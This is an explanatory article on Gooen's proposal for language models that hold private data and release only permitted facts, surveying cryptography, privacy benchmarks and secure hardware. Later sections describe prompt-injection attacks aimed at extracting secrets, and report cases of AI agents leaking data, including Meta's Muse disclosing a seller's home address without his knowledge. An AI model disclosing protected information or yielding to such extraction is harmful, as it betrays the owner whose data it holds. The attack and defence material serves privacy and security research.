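# LLM-Secured Systems: Ozzie Gooen's proposal for language models as keepers of private information

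## The problem of sharing one fact without sharing the rest

An LLM-Secured System (LSS) is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that holds one party's private information. It answers other people's questions about that information and releases only what its instructions allow. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small forecasting and estimation non-profit, proposed the idea in June 2024 in his essay *LLM-Secured Systems*. The proposed uses range from deciding which photographs a cousin may see to checking compliance with arms control treaties.

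Suppose a regulator suspects a company of paying bribes. The company's email archive would probably settle the matter, but it also contains trade secrets, legal advice, salaries and details of employees' private lives. Handing over the archive would reveal far more than the regulator asked for, but the regulator has little reason to believe a summary written by the company. Either the regulator goes without useful information, or the company and its employees risk the misuse of information that has nothing to do with bribery.

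In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency", which they credit to Eric Drexler, for the general aim of allowing the wanted uses of information without the unwanted ones. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards that people set in advance for the particular case about who may learn what, when they may learn it, and what they may then do with it.

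A bomb-sniffing dog does well by this measure because it can signal that a bag is safe without revealing the medicines or letters inside to its handler. It helps that the dog cannot report anything else, whereas a language model that has read an archive can repeat any of it. A driving licence does badly because a customer who only needs to show that she is old enough to enter a bar also shows the doorman her name, address and exact date of birth. She cannot show him the date alone, because he needs the photograph and the rest of the card to know that the date is hers.

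Trask and colleagues mostly set aside the separate question of which standards deserve enforcement. They borrow from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that people care less about preventing information from being shared than about whether it is shared in ways that suit the setting where they gave it. They also concede that the tools are morally neutral. A company could analyse its users' behaviour under perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them.

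### Why sharing is hard to limit

Trask and colleagues trace most of the difficulty to three problems. One is the copy problem, in which whoever receives a piece of information gains control over it. Misuse may later bring legal penalties or damage the recipient's reputation, but no technical barrier prevents it. They doubt that anyone can ever fully solve this problem. A designer can still reduce what is shared, so that the recipient gets an answer but never the records behind it.

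The bundling problem is that sharing one fact often means sharing others with it. Sometimes this is because of the format. Surveillance footage that places a suspect in a street also shows everyone else who walked down it. Sometimes the extra material makes the fact credible, as with the licence. Both problems arise with an email archive, since a single incriminating line may mean little without the messages around it.

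The usual remedy is an auditor who reads everything, reports a little of it and promises to keep the rest private. This protects the company from the regulator, but the auditor then knows more than either of them and could sell, leak or misread the information. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because anyone overseeing the auditor would need the same access and would also need oversight. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, added an edit problem, which is that whoever stores information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

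An LSS is an attempt to replace the human intermediary with a program. That would remove the risks posed by a human auditor's memory and temptations. It would not by itself solve the recursive oversight problem, because somebody still chooses the program, writes its instructions and runs the computer.

### What a full solution has to guarantee

Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components and illustrate them with a sealed letter. The table lists their definitions and the letter example alongside the bribery case.

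| Component | What it guarantees | In a letter | In a search of the company's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Someone can process information without being able to read it | The envelope, which lets the postal service carry the letter unread | Whoever runs the search cannot read the emails |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work back from the result to facts the sender held back | The writer leaves sensitive details out | The regulator cannot reconstruct other emails from the answer |
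| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | The emails really come from the company's servers, unaltered |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processing was correct | The wax seal, which shows that nobody tampered with the letter | The agreed search ran, and the answer is its result |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has assurance that the flow will keep to its intended use | A safe with a combination that only the recipient knows | Neither side can change the question or the rules alone |

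The letter example is easy to remember, but it makes the scheme look easier than it is. A postal service only moves a message and doesn't need to understand it. Trask and colleagues distinguish this from a service such as a doctor's visit or a film recommendation, where the provider has to work on the information. They also distinguish it from what they call an aggregation flow, where the party doing the work wants to learn something for itself, either a broad trend or a single fact buried in many records. The regulator's question is about a single buried fact, and answering it requires all five guarantees at once.

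The guarantees also conflict, because removing detail to protect the sender takes away what the recipient would have used to check the claim. In ordinary life, verifying a claim nearly always requires seeing the information behind it. A tax inspector, for example, examines the cash flows to decide whether they are honest. Digital tools can reduce this need in some cases. With cryptographic signatures and zero-knowledge proofs (which prove that a statement is true and reveal nothing else), a person can show that she is over eighteen without disclosing her birthday. An election authority can publish a total along with evidence for each voter that her vote was counted. Trask and colleagues hoped that auditors would eventually work the same way and learn only the result of an agreed test.

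### What cryptography offers, and where it stops

Two of the three dominant families of tools in this field are secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute an agreed function of their private data and learn only the result. In the classic example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that another party has encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read the result.

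Differential privacy protects the people behind a statistic, usually by adding a measured amount of random noise to it. A method M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

When ε is small, adding or removing one record hardly changes what a differentially private method reports. The US standards agency NIST, which published guidelines on differential privacy guarantees in March 2025, describes differential privacy as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information is in a dataset. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it.

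Now put the regulator's question to each tool: does this archive show misconduct?

Differential privacy fails here because it is designed to hide the influence of any one record, and the evidence may be in a single email. For example, suppose each email is a record and ε is 0.1. If the method would return "yes" 20 per cent of the time without the email in which a manager approves the bribe, it can return "yes" at most about 22 per cent of the time with that email.

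Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption have a different difficulty, which is that someone must first write the question as an exact function. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, point out that the standard tools express this function as a circuit of arithmetic or logical steps, which in practice limits them to comparisons, thresholds and exact matches. They imagine two parties who each hold a secret list of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which illicit patterns the lists share. One list describes a customer making deposits of just under $10,000, and the other describes an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. A protocol that looks for identical entries would find no overlap, even though a person would see at once that both entries describe the same trick.

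These techniques can in theory carry out any computation, including a language model's, so a model could read the archive while it stays encrypted. Researchers have worked hard on this, but it is still very slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small open model with eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) under fully homomorphic encryption. On one H100, a high-end data-centre processor, the model took 366.4 seconds to process an input of 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. That is 4.5 times faster than an earlier method on the same hardware. At that rate, a single processor would need about 33 days to process a million tokens (perhaps a few thousand emails). The model would also be reading the emails in fragments too short to connect one message with the next.

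Larger models fare worse. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running language models and related models under cryptographic protection. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, while production models exceed a trillion. They project that a model of about 70 billion parameters would need minutes to hours for each token. It is hard to tell how quickly the gap is closing, because they found published results that permit a direct comparison for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. Most of the systems also assume that participants follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from it, which a company under investigation might not do.

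More efficient encryption would not fully solve this problem. Multi-party computation guarantees that only the output is revealed, but not that the output is fit to release. If the agreed request is "describe any misconduct", a correct answer might name the employee who reported it. A person or a program still has to judge how much of the answer the regulator should see.

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind argued that a capable model in a suitably restricted environment could act as the trusted third party for tasks too loosely defined for cryptography. They acknowledged that cryptography may remain the better choice for small, well-structured problems, and that with a model, privacy and correctness rest on heuristic assumptions about the model and its surroundings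 instead of on proof. They think part of this weakness is permanent, because ordinary language is too imprecise to map every request onto a mathematical function and prove the answer right. The word "misconduct" is an example, since two lawyers could read the same archive and disagree about whether it contains any.

### Gooen's essay and its reception

Gooen had accepted much the same trade-off seven months earlier. He wrote that an LSS favours flexibility and generality over speed and strong privacy guarantees, in contrast to homomorphic encryption. His essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 June 2024, and also on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a long-standing topic. He called the essay "semi-polished", after about a week's work somewhat outside QURI's main field. He said that he was not at all an expert in internet privacy or language models, and he was also unsure about the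 name "LLM-Secured Systems".

Gooen wrote that the main concepts had existed for quite some time, and that he wanted to give them a formal structure and compile a list of applications. He did this by naming the parts of such a system and the jobs it would do; the essay contains no mathematics and reports no experiment. He also remarked that his list of uses is really about the benefits of very good structured transparency, which other tools might also deliver, so a valuable use on the list is not necessarily an argument for putting a language model in charge of it.

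Besides the work on structured transparency, Gooen credited a paper on language models in information markets and a post by Buck Shlegeris on how powerful AI might make computer security much easier. He also credited Allison Duettmann and the Foresight Institute's idea of "Multipolar Active Shields" (networks of AI agents that manage different types of data) and *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of emulated human minds.

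*LLM-Secured Systems* drew little discussion. Its only comment on the Effective Altruism Forum was an automated summary. On LessWrong, Gooen commented that he was surprised to see "so little engagement" and a net score of zero apart from his own vote. He wondered whether the jargon or some key aspect of the idea had put readers off, and asked for feedback. Low engagement is poor evidence of whether a proposal is sound. Academic work on the idea has meanwhile developed under other names. When Duddu and He built a prototype in 2026, the closest earlier work they identified was the paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

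## What an LLM-Secured System is and how it would work

Gooen defined an LLM-Secured System as essentially an oracle (a program that mainly answers queries) entrusted with confidential information that is continually updated. He expected near-term versions to be a language model inside a simple AI agent, a program that can search files or send emails as well as write text.

Gooen's diagram has four parts. The owner, whom Gooen calls the "observer", is the person or agent whose information the system stores. The data repository holds all the private information, and only the model inside the system should have access to it. The client is the person or agent who asks for information. The goal guides the model's answers. It could be a utility function, which scores how good each outcome would be, or a set of rules of thumb. Gooen expected developers to implement it with a prompt and fine-tuning,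 which is further training on examples. Two systems with the same repository could give the same client opposite answers if their goals differed.

### The lawyer and the machine

Gooen introduced the idea with a thought experiment in which the file-storage company Dropbox sells a premium service called "Legal Data Fiduciary". Customers now set sharing permissions folder by folder. With this service, each customer would explain her preferences to a private human lawyer, who would handle every request. When a cousin asks for photographs, the lawyer looks through the library and sends only those the customer is comfortable sharing. A potential employer receives a job history without the sensitive details. In a legal dispute, the lawyer finds the minimum evidence that the customer was in Hawaii on a particular date. If scientists offer money for data about an illness she has, the lawyer checks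 their claims, makes sure they dispose of the data after use, and asks for her approval before sending anything. The lawyer emails her about each disclosure and consults her whenever the right answer is unclear.

Few people could afford this. A language model would be much cheaper and faster, and Gooen claimed it would have three other advantages. An owner can monitor a machine day and night, which would be impossible with a lawyer. Machines can be identical, so buyers could choose between standard systems with known test results. The owner can also erase anything from a machine's memory.

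These advantages are real but conditional. Somebody has to read the monitoring records, and erasure only helps if nobody copied the information beforehand. A trick that works on one standard system will work on every copy of it. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose her licence, but a model can't be punished this way, so the owner of the information would have to pursue whoever built or ran it.

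### Deciding what to share

Gooen divided the system's work into five functions and thought that even one or two would be useful on their own. One function is querying and analysing the data. His example was a person asking how often she had discussed Mexican food with her family, according to her emails, texts and Facebook notifications. He wrote that no program could yet handle arbitrary questions of this kind. Another function is verifying claims so that clients can rely on the answers. This requires trustworthy data, a well-tested model and confidence that the model's instructions tell it to be truthful.

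The system must also decide what to share with each client, since a cousin and an employer should see different parts of the same year of a person's life. Advanced systems would also negotiate. They might ask why a client wants something, demand proof before releasing certain kinds of data, or bring in a third party.

Gooen offered three methods for deciding what to share. The simplest is a fixed policy, such as filtering each day's information by a set process and sharing a summary of the rest. A fixed policy is easy to check but works poorly for unusual requests. According to *Say Something Else* (2026), agents built on language models cannot protect privacy through fixed filtering rules alone, or by asking users to specify every sensitive detail in advance. What is appropriate to share depends on the context, and people often disagree about what violates their privacy.

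The model could instead guess the owner's preferences from examples and rules of thumb, using a prompt that guides it through a long, specific chain of reasoning. This handles more situations, but the guess is least reliable when a request resembles none of the examples.

Gooen's remaining option is a formal cost-benefit analysis that uses an explicit or estimated utility function. Suppose researchers offer $200 for the owner's medical records, and the model estimates a 1 per cent chance of a leak that would cost her $30,000. The expected loss is $300, so the model refuses. At an estimate of 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be $150 and the model would agree. The decision depends on a probability that nobody has measured, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

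### One request through MyOracle

Gooen thought someone could build a basic LSS within a week using the tools available in June 2024. His hypothetical example, MyOracle, runs Meta's downloadable model Llama 3 on a dedicated server. The owner loads photographs, backups, emails, Facebook posts and other documents, but leaves out passwords and financial data. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The owner also writes a detailed prompt with many examples of how she would respond to different people, and may fine-tune the model on those examples.

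In the Hawaii example, the client requesting proof that the owner was there is the opposing lawyer in the dispute. He logs in with a Google or Facebook account. Gooen limited access to people in the owner's contacts, so she would have to add the lawyer first. The login shows only that the person using the account controls it, not that he is a lawyer or that the dispute exists.

The lawyer types his question into a chat window, and the software searches the repository. It might return a hotel confirmation, a beach photograph and a message to a friend. Each reveals more than he needs to know, such as who shared the room.

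The model then assesses whether the owner would be comfortable sharing the information. Gooen suggested restrictions such as a maximum of three short conversations a day, so the model also checks its past dealings with this client. If the request seems appropriate, the model can send the records as they are or process them first. It might black out everything on the hotel confirmation except the name and dates, or just answer "yes". Answering only "yes" would reveal the least, but the lawyer would have no evidence to show a court.

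If the model is uncertain, it emails the owner for confirmation. A recent case shows why this matters. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported on a man in Toronto who let Meta's AI agent Muse sell his keyboard online. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message saying that the seller was there. A rule requiring Muse to check doubtful requests with the owner would have prevented this only if Muse had recognised the request for an address as doubtful. MyOracle also relies on the model to judge when to email the owner.

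Finally, MyOracle saves the exchange in a log on the server, where the owner can review it. It could also produce regular reports on unusual patterns of requests. The log needs as much protection as the repository, because it records who asked about Hawaii and what the system told them.

### How it differs from existing tools

An access-control list, the usual way of protecting shared files, specifies which users may open which documents. It can't take into account why someone wants access or extract one date from a hotel bill, but users can't gain access through persuasion. *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?* (Hylak, 2026) describes how most products now apply the same principle to AI agents. A developer writes a filter into the database query, where the agent can't change it, so the agent can retrieve only its own user's emails. The model in an LSS needs access to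 the data such a filter would block, because it reads everything and then chooses what an outsider may know.

A chatbot that answers questions about a set of documents may use the same software as MyOracle, but its user normally has the right to read all the documents, so the best answer is the most complete one. A client of an LSS does not have that right, so a complete answer may be a serious failure.

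Trask and colleagues thought the most important promise of cryptographic protocols was that a service could process people's data without any trusted third party. But these protocols need an exactly specified question. An LSS can handle loosely worded questions, but it requires a trusted third party.

The cost of that exchange shows up when MyOracle is set against the five components of structured transparency.

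| Component | What MyOracle provides | What the parties must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Clients never see the repository, but the model reads it unencrypted | The owner must trust whoever hosts the server, unless she runs it herself |
| Output privacy | The model withholds details, and conversation limits slow down repeated questioning | The owner must trust the model's judgement |
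| Input verification | Nothing beyond the documents the owner chose to load | The client must trust the owner not to forge or omit any |
| Output verification | A log on the owner's server | The client must trust the host to run the stated model and keep an honest log, and the model to answer correctly |
| Flow governance | The owner controls the prompt, the examples and the limits | The client must trust the owner not to change them |

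Trask and colleagues point out that not every exchange needs all five. A cousin who wants holiday pictures has no reason to suspect a forgery, but the opposing lawyer does, and MyOracle gives him little more than the owner's word that the information is genuine.

### Whose interests the system serves

Gooen wrote that an LSS set up by the owner would represent her interests, while one set up by a third party to monitor her would balance her privacy against the need to reveal key information. Some of his proposed uses fit neither description. In one, opposing sides in a potential conflict submit their secrets so that the system can assess each side's chances of success. This system would have to be neutral, but Gooen did not treat neutrality as a separate role.

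The choice of role would change the bribery investigation considerably. If the company installs the LSS as its own agent, the company writes the LSS's goal, and the regulator needs assurance. The regulator would have about as much reason to trust an answer of "no bribes found" as a letter from the company's lawyers, unless it could check the model, its instructions and the emails.

If the regulator installs the LSS as a monitor, the regulator writes the goal and has less reason to doubt the answers. The company and its employees now need assurance that the system will report evidence of bribery and nothing else. The regulator still can't be sure that the system sees all the evidence, because managers could have arranged the bribes on private phones. Gooen recognised this problem and thought that ruling out secret accounts might require monitoring everything a person or organisation does,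 which would be possible only later and probably only in exceptional circumstances.

With a neutral system, the two sides have to agree on the goal, and both need assurance that neither can change it alone. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal for third-party audits, has both parties sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the computation steps and the outputs to be released. This protects each side from tampering by the other, but if the plan contains a mistake, the side that benefits can refuse to correct it.

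### Systems that negotiate with one another

A cautious LSS might question a client at length about why he wants the information. Gooen proposed that the client bring his own LSS, which would hold information about him and could vouch for his intentions without revealing too much else. Gooen compared this to two people who communicate only through their lawyers. If the systems did not trust each other, they could use third-party systems to check particular details.

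In Gooen's far more ambitious examples, firms could require certain employees and financial traders to communicate only through monitored systems, making it harder for them to exchange inside information. People could each give their book reviews, job histories and social media posts to one personal system instead of to Goodreads, LinkedIn and Facebook. If somebody asked what it was like to work at Microsoft, many people's systems would negotiate over what to contribute to the answer.

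Simple versions of this already exist. Hylak quotes a man who had his personal agent ask his sister's agent for her Netflix code. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* that the agents completed 186 transactions totaling just over $4,000. This shows that agents can reach agreements for people, but the figures don't measure how well the agents kept those people's secrets, and bargaining over used goods involves few secrets.

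Negotiation becomes harder when the thing for sale is itself a secret, because one side has to disclose it first.

### A test of erasable memory

Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox, which Kenneth Arrow described. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. A buyer who could reliably forget the information would escape the paradox. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated market in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), the paper on information markets that Gooen credited.

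The Information Bazaar is a market stocked with passages from 725 research papers on language models. A buyer agent receives a budget and one of 110 questions, each of which a model wrote from a single passage, and posts a request. Vendor agents reply with offers that contain the full text of a passage and its price. The buyer agent reads the offers, buys the passages it wants and forgets the rest. It uses only the purchased passages in its answer. This reverses the usual arrangement of an LSS, since the model that sees the secret works for the client, and the seller is protected only if that model forgets the passages it didn't buy.

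The researchers compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the paper and section titles. In one experiment, an agent chose among the passage the question was based on and two alternatives. Llama 2 bought only the right passage 18.34 percentage points more often when it could read the passages, compared with gains of 17.24 points for GPT-4 and 4.79 for GPT-3.5. Much of Llama 2's gain came from buying fewer unnecessary passages, as it bought the right passage together with others 13.06 points less often. The reported changes for each model are changes in shares and should add up to zero, but they don't, so they are better treated as approximate.

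Inspection also improved the final answers that Llama 2 wrote, especially at higher spending. Without it, quality stopped rising after about $50 of simulated spending. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgements it agreed with two people about as often as the two agreed with each other.

The agents made mistakes when buying. The order of the options influenced all three models' choices, and GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless its prompt made it simulate a debate first. Those models are now several generations old, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

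*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) identifies another weakness, which would remain even with a better model. An agent can read a passage in full and still lack the context needed to value it. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening. One piece of information raises this estimate to 40 per cent, and a second lowers it to 20. A seller who knows both earns more by offering only the first, because the buyer seems to learn more from it. The paper proposes letting the agent inspect further information about the information on offer before it decides. An LSS that represents its owner could similarly mislead a client by releasing a true fact without the one that qualifies it.

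The larger limitation is that Rahaman and colleagues built the forgetting into their simulator, which controlled the buyer agents and erased the rejected offers. No experiment included a host that tried to cheat. The results therefore show that temporary access is useful to buyers, but not whether sellers could safely grant it. Schlegel and Sun note in *Conditional Recall* (2025) that a computer agent could keep hidden copies of what it claims to have forgotten unless technology prevents it.

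One candidate is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor's agent and an investor's agent bargaining inside one. If the agents reach a deal, the program releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything.

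Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, the investor could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 40. Inside the TEE, she can safely reveal everything, and the agents split the extra 60 equally, leaving her with 70 and the investor with 30. In general, if the inventor could obtain a fraction α of the full value alone, her share rises from α to (1 + α)/2. The model allows for imperfect hardware by capping the value of the secrets the TEE can protect. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the cap would disclose only part of it.

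These gains depend on the agents disclosing information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and had another model score how much each disclosed, from 0 to 1. Across 2,000 runs, the average was 0.303 when the models were told there was no TEE and 0.445 when they were told there was one. Some agents could also request an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware showing which program is running. A passing result raised the average only slightly, to 0.468, and three of the ten models disclosed less after seeing it. A failing result reduced disclosure in every model and lowered the average to 0.091.

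The models reacted sensibly to a warning, but many also accepted an unsupported claim in a prompt, and a dishonest host could easily write one. Bottazzi and Park ran the experiment outside a TEE, with simulated attestations, to save money and time. They note that if a follow-up ran inside a real TEE, outsiders could not read the agents' replies to score them.

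## Whether a language model can be trusted with the secrets

In June 2024, Gooen thought language models were too unreliable and opaque to handle confidential data in most applications. He suggested starting with uses where a leak would do little harm or where a person stays in charge. A model could draft emails from private notes, for example, or filter documents for an auditor who already has permission to read them. He also recommended complete logs, since he expected many attacks to be easy to spot.

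Two of his safeguards limit the damage even when the model fails. One is a fixed output limit, enforced by ordinary code. Gooen's example allowed 20 lines a day per person and 100 in total. The other adds the model to an existing permissions system and lets it only restrict access further. The model could then wrongly deny a client a file, but it could not give him one that the existing system would have refused. This restriction would also keep the model from doing MyOracle's main job, which is to release one fact from a file the client may not open.

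To be trusted with secrets, a language model must judge correctly what to release and stick to that judgement when a client tries to trick it. Whoever runs the computer must not be able to read the data or swap the program. The answers the rules permit must also not reveal the secret when combined.

### Judging what to release

Shumailov and colleagues call their version of the idea a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree in advance on a model, a prompt, and limits on the input and output. For the two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer, the prompt tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise. The inputs must be 32-bit whole numbers, and a filter blocks every output except those two words. Even a badly faulty model can then reveal only one bit, the information in a single yes or no, though it may still name the wrong millionaire.

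The environment needs three properties. It must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing from the data it processes. It must have explicit information flow control, meaning that the rules for what goes in and out are fixed and users can verify the model, the prompt and the limits. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. Shumailov and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that all three were only partly achievable. MyOracle would deliberately not be stateless, because it checks its log of past dealings with a client before it answers.

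In one test of capability, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, received a thousand random graphs of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring in three colours, and had to check whether any two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring, it was right 83 per cent of the time, but it approved only 14 per cent of the valid ones. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the colourings were valid, so a program that approved every colouring would have been right about twice as often. The model did better when it wrote code to check the colouring, which suggests leaving exact questions to ordinary software.

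That result is now out of date. Newer models complete office tasks with few failures, but their discretion has not improved as much. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, gave 12 agents 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, calendars and other applications. The agents could complete every task without disclosing protected details. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job applicant, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sent the hiring manager a sensitive background check as well.

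Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99.0 per cent of the tasks and leaked something in 94.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software did best, leaking in 32.5 per cent of tasks on the first run. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, that agent leaked at least once in 46.0 per cent of them. The surrounding software also made a difference, as the same Claude model leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks in another framework, OpenClaw.

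These percentages do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions to tempt agents into oversharing and kept only the tasks on which an earlier OpenAI model had leaked. They also withheld the privacy rules from the agents, whereas the owner of an LSS would write a detailed prompt. The pattern of leaks is more informative. On average, the agents disclosed 17.1 per cent of the protected credit card details but 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. They were much better at protecting information that looks sensitive in any setting than information that is sensitive only in context, and an owner would want an LSS to recognise both.

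In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues at Google Research tested six models on 986 task sequences, most of them about six steps long, in which new emails and notes arrive between steps. Depending on the model, between 68.1 and 89.5 per cent of steps were free of leaks, but only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of whole sequences were, because small risks at each step add up. If each step independently had an 89.5 per cent chance of being free of leaks, about 51 per cent of six-step sequences would be too, which is close to the best model's result. Users would rarely notice the leaks, because at least 85 per cent of them came in steps where the agent did what the user had asked.

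Adding an instruction to protect privacy changed the share of clean steps by at most 3.2 percentage points, and lowered it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Staab and colleagues got much better results from a separate planning stage, in which the model lists each piece of data it plans to send, considers what the recipient already knows and could infer, and removes what the task does not need. This cut the number of leaking steps by 53 to 80 per cent. It also made the agents less useful, by an amount that varied greatly between models, and nearly quadrupled the running time for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The software did not force the agents to follow their plans.

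Like MyOracle, which emails its owner when in doubt, the models here could consult a simulated user. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about a quarter of its steps, and counting approved disclosures as acceptable raised its share of clean sequences from 68.8 to 80.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 did better on this measure, but it asked in 89.4 per cent of steps, which would leave the owner doing most of the work the system was meant to spare her. The simulated user also agreed to nearly everything, and a busy owner might do the same.

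### Hostile questions

Nobody in those tests was trying to extract a secret. A client of an LSS may have good reason to try and can use prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input to make the model depart from its instructions.

Duddu and He built their prototype with such clients in mind. In one experiment, one party supplied a document and others asked questions about it, some of them hostile. The attacks included pretending to be a developer who needed debugging output, asking for the secret in encoded form, and opening with at least two dozen examples of a model giving secrets away. The attacker knew which items were secret and adjusted the questions based on the replies.

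The defence has two layers. The first is latent adversarial training, which searches for small changes to the model's internal activity that would make it reveal a protected item, then trains the model to resist them. The second is a filter, another model that reads each answer before release and rewrites any that contain protected material. The table gives the percentage of released answers that disclosed a protected item. The attack columns count only exact wording. The indirect columns, for questions that asked the model to describe or spell out the secret, also count paraphrases.

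| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, after training | Attack, training and filter | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, training and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 100 | 18 | 1 | 64 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 11 | 1 | 49 | 5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 57 | 16 | 1 | 66 | 3 |

Training provided most of the protection against attacks but was unreliable on its own. It raised the rate at which Gemma repeated secrets word for word under indirect questioning from 22 to 33 per cent, and only the filter lowered that rate.

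Accuracy fell modestly. The answers' similarity to the correct ones dropped by 0.009 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests dropped by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The slowdown was greater. A model took two or three seconds to answer, checking the answer added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a suspicious answer added another 29.4 seconds.

A leakage rate of 1 per cent is a large improvement, but a patient attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, he would have an even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts, which would take 23 days under MyOracle's limit of three conversations a day.

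The experiment was also easier than an LSS's real work because software had marked the sensitive items in advance, looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Duddu and He point out that neither the training nor the filter protects an item the software missed, and that the test would not count its disclosure as a leak, so true leakage may be higher. An email in which a manager writes that he "would rather not put this in writing" contains nothing on that list, yet it could be the most sensitive message in a company's archive.

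The figures for paraphrased leaks have a further weakness. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, as the filter and as the judge that decided whether an answer had leaked. They chose it to be unrelated to the three models under test, but it may miss the same subtle hints as a judge that it missed as a filter. The counts of exact wording do not have this problem because they come from simple text matching.

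All these attacks came through the client's questions, but an LSS that indexes its owner's incoming mail can also be attacked by email. Anyone can send her a message containing instructions for the model and wait for the system to retrieve it. Other agents can also influence what an agent discloses. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) placed agents holding private profiles of their users in a simulated social network, and found them at least five times as likely to disclose something sensitive after another agent had done so. Leakage rates stayed above 37.8 per cent even with explicit instructions to protect privacy. Where many LSSs interact, a leak by one could therefore make others more likely to leak.

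### A host who cannot look inside

A discreet model is no help if the operator of the server can read the repository directly. The main technical answer is to run the model in a TEE, whose memory the processor encrypts and closes to the rest of the machine's software. Attestation, the signed statement of which program is running there, takes four steps:

1. The client sends the machine a nonce, a fresh random number.
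2. The processor computes a hash of the program in the TEE. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. It signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects. In symbols, the attestation is σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).
4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. He also checks that the nonce is his own, so that the host cannot replay an old attestation.

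Duddu and He extended this from the program to the whole exchange. Their system signs hashes of the model, the prompt, the private document and the answer, so a client can check, without seeing the document, that the agreed model produced the answer from it. The signatures added at most about 0.1 per cent to the running time. They prove which model produced the answer, but not that the answer is good or that the document is genuine.

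Even a sound TEE can leak through side channels, which are observable effects of a computation such as its timing or power use. A longer answer takes longer to write, so the host could guess at its contents by timing it. Duddu and He closed this channel by making the model always produce the same amount of text and discarding the padding. The host may also see which records the software fetches. With ordinary retrieval, an observer could pick out a relevant record 63 per cent of the time. Making the model read every record in a fixed order reduced this to 5 per cent, but reading takes about two seconds a record. One pass through 100,000 emails would take more than two days, and Duddu and He consider the method impractical for databases above that size.

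They left attacks on the TEE hardware itself out of scope. Such attacks are a serious problem for the whole approach. *TEE.fail*, which researchers disclosed in October 2025, undermined the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia equipment. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device cost under $1,000 to build from ordinary parts, and in some cases it recovered the secret attestation keys of fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker could run an AI model with no TEE protection and still pass Nvidia's checks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. AMD planned no firmware update.

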